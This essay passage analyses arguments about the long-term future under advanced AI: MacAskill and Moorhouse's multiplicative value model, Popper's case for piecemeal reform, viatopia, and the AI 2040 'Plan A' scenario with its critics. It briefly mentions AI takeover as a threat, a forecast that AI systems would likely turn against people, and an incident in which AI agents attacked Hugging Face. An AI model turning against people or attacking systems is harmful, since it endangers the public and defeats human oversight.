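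This makes the claim much stronger than it sounds. If a peaceful, happy world has a value of only 0.4, it is worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance that everyone dies. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, though they say their view doesn't seem intuitively obvious to them.

### What could be wrong with a happy world?

Their test case is a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Many people would say this is as good as the future could get.

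MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways in which such a world could have a serious moral flaw without its inhabitants noticing. It might be too small. If each additional happy life makes the world better, a civilization that stays near one star misses out on nearly all the value it could have had, but the people who could have lived never exist to object. On some other theories of population ethics, a huge population of happy but very short-lived beings would be worse than no population at all.

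If artificial minds have feelings and people own them like software, most of the beings in this future might be much worse off than they could be. If they instead get full rights, including the vote, they could multiply until they outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. Most Americans (72%) oppose legal rights for AI. Withholding those rights would avoid the second outcome but risk the first.

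People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Money, health and education help people on nearly any theory of well-being, so the theories seldom conflict in practice today. A civilization that could design minds would have to choose between them. It might fill the galaxy with machines in permanent bliss that have no friends and understand nothing. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would call this wonderful, but to someone who also values friendship and knowledge it would be an almost total waste.

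MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that most people in history lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and that often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. People with very different moral views think the present world is deeply flawed. A cosmopolitan points to children dying of preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion to over 70 million abortions a year, and an environmentalist to the loss of species.

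The historical examples are good evidence that people can overlook great wrongs. They are weaker evidence about common-sense utopia, because most of them involved suffering, whereas most of the flaws on the list depend on disputed theories about what has value. For example, a reader who thinks that nobody is wronged by never being born would not count the first item as a flaw.

### Multiplying five scores

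To explain how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent world, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that value might work like a product of several factors. These could include happiness, freedom and diversity:

value = x₁ × x₂ × ... × xₙ

Here each x is a score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the results look like this:

| Scores on the five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on each | 0.98 | 0.90 |
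| 0.9 on each | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 on each | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 1 on four, 0 on the other | 0.80 | 0 |

A world that scores 0.8 on all five factors has only a third of the maximum value, even though it sounds excellent. A world that is perfect on four factors and fails completely on the fifth is worth no more than extinction. To be a eutopia, a world would have to score about 0.98 on every factor.

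Forethought's own version draws each factor's score at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average score is 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected value of a future with n factors is 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of only 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures would be worth at least half that.

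The model multiplies the scores and treats the factors as independent, and a critic could reject either choice. Severe depression can ruin a life in which everything else is going well, which supports multiplying, but chronic back pain usually makes a good life worse without making it worthless. If value were the average of the scores, the world with four perfect scores and a zero would be worth 0.8 instead of 0. As for independence, a civilization wise enough to treat artificial minds well would probably also think carefully about population and space, so high scores would tend to occur together, as the successes did in the example of the ten steps.

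Critics also object that a product of positive numbers can never be negative, although a future could be worse than extinction. People might spread suffering animals across the galaxy, or create and torment vast numbers of artificial minds. Greater wealth and power would then do more harm, so helping humanity expand could be a mistake.

Allowing negative scores would not fix the formula either, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a world that was terrible in two ways would count as good. MacAskill acknowledges in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that the series mostly sets terrible futures aside. He adds that preventing enormous suffering might be the top priority, depending on one's values.

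### Where the figure of 36 comes from

MacAskill uses the same scale to compare two ways of improving the future. One is to make survival more likely, which for him includes preventing a permanent takeover by AI. The other is to make the future better if people do survive. If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the future given survival, then

expected value = S × F

He supposes that S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to what he believes. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

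The ratio changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Chance of survival | Value if people survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best surviving future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 points | 9 points | 1 |

Someone who thinks survival nearly guarantees a eutopia should care more about survival. So should someone who puts the chance of ruin above 90%, as Nate Soares did, even if they agree with MacAskill about everything else.

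The figure of 36 also comes from comparing complete solutions, which nobody has. Raising F by one percentage point is worth only eight times as much as raising S by one point, and might be far harder. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He also accepts that people have special obligations to those alive now, which generally favor preventing extinction.

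### Is it reasonable to be so fussy?

The most natural reply is that common-sense utopia is good enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best, and "fussy" if it doesn't. They argue that easygoing views are surprisingly hard to defend.

Suppose value rises in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. On this view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the view.

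One can avoid this conclusion by putting an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point extra happy people add almost nothing. But the limit has to apply to what humanity contributes. If it applied to the whole universe, which may be infinite, humanity's share would be so small that doubling it would still roughly double the value humanity added.

A limit on humanity's contribution can cause trouble too. Suppose we add up good and bad things separately, with the same limit on each, and a happy society around one star gets at least halfway to the limit on good. Now imagine a civilization around 10²² stars where life is wonderful except at one star, where it is as bad as it is good at each of the others. The suffering there gets at least halfway to the limit on bad, so it cancels at least half of the value of all the other stars combined.

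Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this and gives an easygoing view. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance it would be worthless, and adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great.

Although this shows that a tidy easygoing theory has strange consequences, a fussy theory has them too. A person may reasonably believe that common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with everyone's lives, and be more confident of that than of any formula for adding up value across galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is strongest against people who already think that the number of happy lives matters without limit.

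Someone unsure which theory is right could average the values the theories assign. In one of their examples, a person gives equal weight to three views that value common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which counts as a mostly-great future. They reject this way of averaging because it makes a theory's influence depend on the size of the universe, and the methods they prefer give more weight to the fussy view that assigns 0.0001.

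### Can people steer for the island?

A rare kind of outcome can still be likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but airplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, considers whether people might aim for a near-best future in the same way.

People might want the future they are promised if nearly everyone came to agree on what is good and wanted to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this will happen. People agree now partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, and partly because few have thought very far about ethics. With more thought, small differences in their views could become large ones, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions can be far apart after a hundred miles.

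Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and going on strike, but the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do this, and neither could artificial minds designed never to complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes in people's reasoning, but people might choose advisers that share their views, as politicians do. Greater wealth might not make people much more generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of those earnings.

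They put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies. Each group would get almost everything it wanted, even though they disagreed about ethics. Some groups could even share the same resources, for example by creating beings who are both blissful and wise.

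Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose. It also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless an animal lover paid him not to. If he carried out such threats on a large scale, the suffering could outweigh the gains from trade. And if a few people had all the power, perhaps none of them would hold the views worth trading for. This danger is partly why MacAskill wants people to aim first for viatopia, an intermediate society that keeps many options open.

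MacAskill used to think the future would have less than 1% of its possible value if people survived. The arguments about trade and agreement raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. These are personal judgments, and the comparison with survival is sensitive to them. With an 80% chance of survival, the ratio is 36 if the future has 10% of its possible value, and 76 if it has 5%.

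## Can a utopia guide action if it fails as a forecast?

William MacAskill thinks the future will probably fall far short of the best one people could reach, but he still wants them to aim for it. An aim can be reasonable even when it is unlikely to be achieved, but people can do great harm in pursuing it. Several twentieth-century governments killed millions for the sake of an ideal society. Karl Popper, who denied that history has laws, also wrote the best-known warning against utopian politics.

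### Popper's two engineers

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted two approaches to reform. A utopian engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and judges every measure by whether it brings that society closer. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils in the existing society and tries to remove them one at a time, for instance by introducing unemployment insurance.

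Popper preferred piecemeal reform mainly because people can learn from it. Officials can see when a new insurance scheme fails and change it without major disruption. But if a government rebuilds the economy, the schools and the courts all at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Rebuilding so much also takes great power, and people are afraid to complain to rulers who have it, so the rulers don't hear about their mistakes. The work would take longer than a lifetime, and the next leaders might have a different ideal.

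Popper also feared that a utopian blueprint gives its supporters an excuse to harm people now. A perfect society that lasted forever would be so valuable that almost any sacrifice would look small by comparison. He argued that living people have as strong a claim to consideration as later generations. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's scale raises the same worry, because it can rank a gamble with a 40% chance of extinction above a peaceful, happy world.

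Popper accepted that a piecemeal reformer might hope for a perfect society one day. He objected only to rebuilding all of society to fit such an ideal.

Some changes can't be made piecemeal, though. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in one night in 1967, and a gradual switch would have killed people. Piecemeal reform also relies on mistakes staying small enough to correct. A superintelligence with bad aims might leave no one able to correct it, so Popper's reasoning supports great caution about building one.

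### Hope as a method

The German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch found utopian wishes in daydreams, fairy tales, fashion and medicine. In *The Principle of Hope*, published in the 1950s, he argued that such wishes can alert people to possibilities that have not yet been realized. He called a utopia "abstract" if it is only wishful, like a dream of winning the lottery, which would change nothing except the dreamer's own life. A "concrete" utopia responds to a real possibility and moves people to act on it.

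The two are hard to tell apart in advance. Bloch himself put his hopes in the Soviet Union and defended Stalin's show trials in the 1930s, the sort of mistake Popper worried about.

The British sociologist Ruth Levitas defines utopia more loosely, as the expression of a desire for a better way of living, whether or not it is possible. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), she describes three ways to use utopias. People can identify the ideal society implied by a political program, ask what kind of people would live in it and whether they would flourish, and design alternative institutions in enough detail for others to criticize. She treats every such design as provisional.

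Her method works well on writing about AI. Asking who would own the machines in Sam Altman's gentle Singularity reveals the kind of society it assumes but doesn't describe. Nick Bostrom, writing about life in a solved world, asks whether people would flourish there.

This is a good partial answer to Popper, since nobody needs dictatorial power to criticize the present by comparing it with something better. But a government deciding whether to approve a new data center needs more than such criticism.

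### Problems, ideals and waystations

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay that MacAskill published in January, compares three views of what people should aim at during the transition to superintelligence.

One view is that people should solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill attributes it to Popper and to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who coined the word "protopia" for a world that gets slightly better each year, even though its solutions keep creating new problems. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in this view but thinks it is not enough, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would have to choose between them. They might also choose quick gains that make the long-term future worse.

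MacAskill rejects the view that people should work out the ideal society and aim straight for it. He argues that people have been confidently wrong about perfection since Plato's *Republic*, and he expects that later generations would find any utopia designed today abhorrent.

He recommends aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Lost hikers can similarly climb to higher ground and look around, even if they don't know where they should end up.

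To say what the higher ground might be, MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would help a society whatever future its members prefer:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
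- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He also wants a viatopia to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win. The list is provisional.

Viatopia grew out of the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. The long reflection would be a stable period in which people, safe from catastrophe, would debate what a good life is before deciding what to do with the future. MacAskill now treats it as one possible viatopia.

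### Does viatopia smuggle in an ideal?

A society in which people keep revising their values would, to some extent, favor some ways of life over others. It would suit a philosopher better than a believer who thinks God has already settled which values are right. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued similarly against Rawls in 1973 that primary goods are not equally useful for every way of life. Wealth is more useful to someone who wants to travel than to someone who wants to live in a simple religious community.

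The definition also assumes that people should be on track for a near-best future. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that such futures are rare, which is why careful steering matters so much to MacAskill. Someone who thinks an ordinary happy world is good enough has less reason to delay settling on one.

These assumptions are much weaker than those in a blueprint. Most people, across most sets of values, want to avoid extinction and war, and a believer and a philosopher can both use a cure for malaria. The list is a reasonable basis for agreement as long as its supporters don't call it neutral.

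Viatopia is hard to tell apart from piecemeal reform, since a follower of Popper would also want less war and disease. The two differ most clearly when a quick gain would close off later choices. Suppose a company offered to end poverty next year in exchange for permanent control of all AI. Someone who looked only at the most urgent problem might accept, while someone aiming for viatopia would refuse.

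### Who would agree to it?

In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) is optimistic that AI companies, governments and the public would all accept viatopia. Arel argues that most people do not try to maximize anything and are content once their main needs are met. Advanced AI could easily meet those needs while society went on thinking. Arel also notes that the heads of most leading AI companies signed principles in 2017 committing them to safe and widely shared AI.

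The companies gave up very little by signing principles. Arel admits that competition may be pushing them away from the public benefit, perhaps because each believes it can do good only by winning the race. This competitive pressure is the main obstacle, and it would remain even if every executive sincerely wanted a viatopia.

The public is probably easier to persuade about caution than about where AI should lead. Most Americans in the Pew survey thought AI was advancing too quickly, but most in the Blue Rose poll rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, which some viatopias might eventually lead to. The long reflection would also require somebody to have enough power over the whole world to stop anyone from making irreversible changes, and they might not want to give up that power when the reflection was over.

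### Faster or slower?

MacAskill criticizes piecemeal reform because it can't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down so that society can become wiser and safer first. His own list doesn't settle this either, because abundance and scientific knowledge favor speed while low catastrophic risk favors delay.

Whether to delay superintelligence depends on how many deaths it would prevent and how much the delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths that could have been prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The delay would therefore save more of the people now alive than would die because of it if it reduced the risk by more than about 7.5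 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a third of the deaths, a reduction of about 2.5 points would be enough. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

Viatopia supplies none of these numbers, but it favors delay when they are uncertain, because people can still build superintelligence after waiting but may not be able to undo building it too early. Arel suggests avoiding part of the dilemma by slowing the dangerous uses of AI and speeding up others, such as those in health and education. That would help, but many of the same abilities serve both kinds of use.

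### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, launched *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story in which governments carry out "Plan A" and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote at the launch that Plan A is "a recommendation, *not* a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". They called it the least bad plan they knew of.

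The story begins with a race that looks likely to end in disaster. By the 2028 US presidential election, AI is the main issue, and the candidates debate five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up its lead over China |
| B | Slows down a little and also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage |
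| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
| S | Joins other countries in shutting down the development of more capable AI |

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips in 2029 and send inspectors to each other's data centers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

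All new AI research and training then happens in public, though customers' conversations with the models are supposed to stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this would help outsiders check for danger and hidden agendas. It would also let companies in other countries catch up, so that no single firm or government had all the power.

In the mid-2030s, developers pause when AI systems match the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centers and use them to work out how to give a superintelligence good aims. Around 2040, if this work has succeeded, people hand some final powers to AI, such as a veto over launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

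Alexander's main reason for not waiting longer is that agreements fall apart. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A government might also be training a dangerous AI on chips that inspectors had missed, and the group estimates that this could succeed after somewhat more than a decade.

Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection was that building more computers during the delay could make a breakdown of the deal worse. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times as fast, so a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. If the last step to superintelligence would have taken a year, it would then take about five weeks. To address this, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both governments would hold switches that could destroy the new data centers and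 return the world roughly to where it was before the deal. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

### Too many things have to go right

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, at first thought "too many low probability things" had to go right for Plan A to work. He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and that the plan was still the best available. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects Hobbhahn's reaction and many others in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that unlikely things happen all the time, so a story with none of them would be even less likely.

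The group itself thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives it or something like it a 5 to 20% chance. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He also thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even under Plan A. His figures therefore imply about a 15% chance that the world both adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe (0.18 × 0.85).

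As a forecast of a good future, that is poor. As an aim, it depends on the alternatives. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against people. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 55% without the plan and 15% with it. Raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point then lowers the overall risk by

0.01 × (55 − 15) = 0.4 percentage points

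With 8 billion people alive, this amounts to an expected 32 million lives saved. A skeptic might think the plan would lower the risk only from 3% to 2%. In that case, the same effort would save a fortieth as many lives in expectation, and the plan's costs might easily outweigh that benefit.

An aim doesn't have to be likely to succeed, but the case for it still depends on forecasts of what will happen if nobody acts. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he would oppose Plan A if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would lean toward it if he were sure superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Since he is sure of neither, he suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown more seriously if enough of them appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts people would keep the agreement, because developers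 have rushed past earlier warning signs.

The comparison to ten steps to utopia is less damaging than it seems, because a partial success may still be useful. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write the plan, thinks inspections and open research alone would achieve a lot. He is probably right about open research. A partial success of the whole deal is less likely to help, because if the deal collapsed after several years, with its destruction switches broken, it could leave the world with far more computing power and no trust.

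China and the United States would also have to want the same deal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Washington would refuse the very terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Inspections cannot solve that problem, because they only show whether each side is keeping its promises. The group expects China to agree because it is behind and would welcome a tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees itself as losing, since it leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else.

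### Is it a blueprint?

Séb Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, one of the companies Plan A would restrict. He called the plan an "administrative utopia", objecting that it stacks one disputed assumption on another and gives governments tools they could use for repression. He thinks societies should mostly rely on trial and error, which is similar to Popper's argument.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan gives people ten more years of trial and error than a race would, with the evidence in public. The plan proposes no world regulator, and private companies would still compete. Larsen followed the launch with a list of unsolved problems, which suggests that the plan is not meant as a finished blueprint.

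The reply is convincing about what happens once the deal exists, but less so about how to reach it, because two rival powers would have to remake the whole chip industry within a few years. Kokotajlo has since moved toward a more piecemeal approach. He told Lawfare that he may regret a story in which nothing important happens before the deal with China, and he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. Popper would probably have approved, since this would test some of the rules with less disruption.

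Popper's concern about unchecked power applies most strongly to the parts the scenario leaves vague. For example, in the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which American regulators think is dangerous. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a real treaty would have a procedure for settling such disputes, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even this arrangement is better than the present one.

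The same critic worries that if most work and politics ran through AI, governments could watch nearly everything. The plan guarantees full privacy for computing equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but allows up to 100 billion without that guarantee. The author made a real concession, that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and also argued that a race would threaten privacy even more. That argument will persuade only readers who accept the group's forecast in *AI 2027*, where a race leads to extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

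The group also doesn't make clear which good decisions it predicts and which it merely hopes for. Alexander says that in the scenario America "makes only good choices", while other countries follow their own interests. The AI Futures Project says it is recommending that the plan be adopted but predicting the effects that follow. Richard Ngo, who gave the group feedback on drafts, calls this mixture "selective optimism", and the group admits that it should have separated the two better. Readers can't tell how much the happy ending proves unless they know whether wise regulators are an assumption or a result.

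### Eight percent in work

By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Most adults in the Blue Rose poll rejected a world without work, so many of them would probably call this a dystopia, even though it comes from a plan for a good outcome.

When Luisa Rodriguez asked what living through this would be like, Kokotajlo said people's material needs would be "more than met". He expected robots to build them new apartments and a "citizens' dividend" to replace their wages. He also expected "massive disruption" in politics, religion and everyday life, some of it good and some bad. In their summary, Rodriguez and Cox call the upheaval "bewildering and scary".

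That answer is honest, but it is mostly about money. People in Bharat Ramamurti's survey generally preferred a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income, and a dividend does not give anyone a sense of purpose.

The dividend is uncertain too. According to Alexander, it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase in two years, because the government ties it to the production of computing power. Mowshowitz thinks the plan could work with much slower growth. The inspections probably could, but if AI took most jobs and the economy grew only moderately, people would lose their wages without getting the wealth that is supposed to replace them.

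The group's best defense is that Plan A does not cause the loss of work. If AI systems can do nearly every job more cheaply than people, a race would eliminate those jobs too, and sooner, leaving less time to arrange a dividend. This is a good reply to someone who prefers a race, but not to someone who would rather stop AI at a level that leaves most people employed. Rodriguez and Cox report that even today's models would transform society over 20 years if nobody improved them, so stopping earlier would still bring large benefits. But it would also mean giving up the expert-level systems that are supposed to make superintelligence safe.

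The AI Futures Project takes that alternative, Plan S, seriously. One member wrote in a discussion of the plan that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The group does not recommend it, mainly because it expects a complete shutdown to be unstable. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S and doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

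Alexander offers a more modest use for the scenario. When a politician proposes to ban data centers or weaken safety rules, Alexander wants readers to ask where the proposal leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. This is how Levitas wanted utopias to be used. Readers can use the scenario to expose a vague promise about AI even if no government ever adopts it, and even if they would hate to live in the 2037 it describes.
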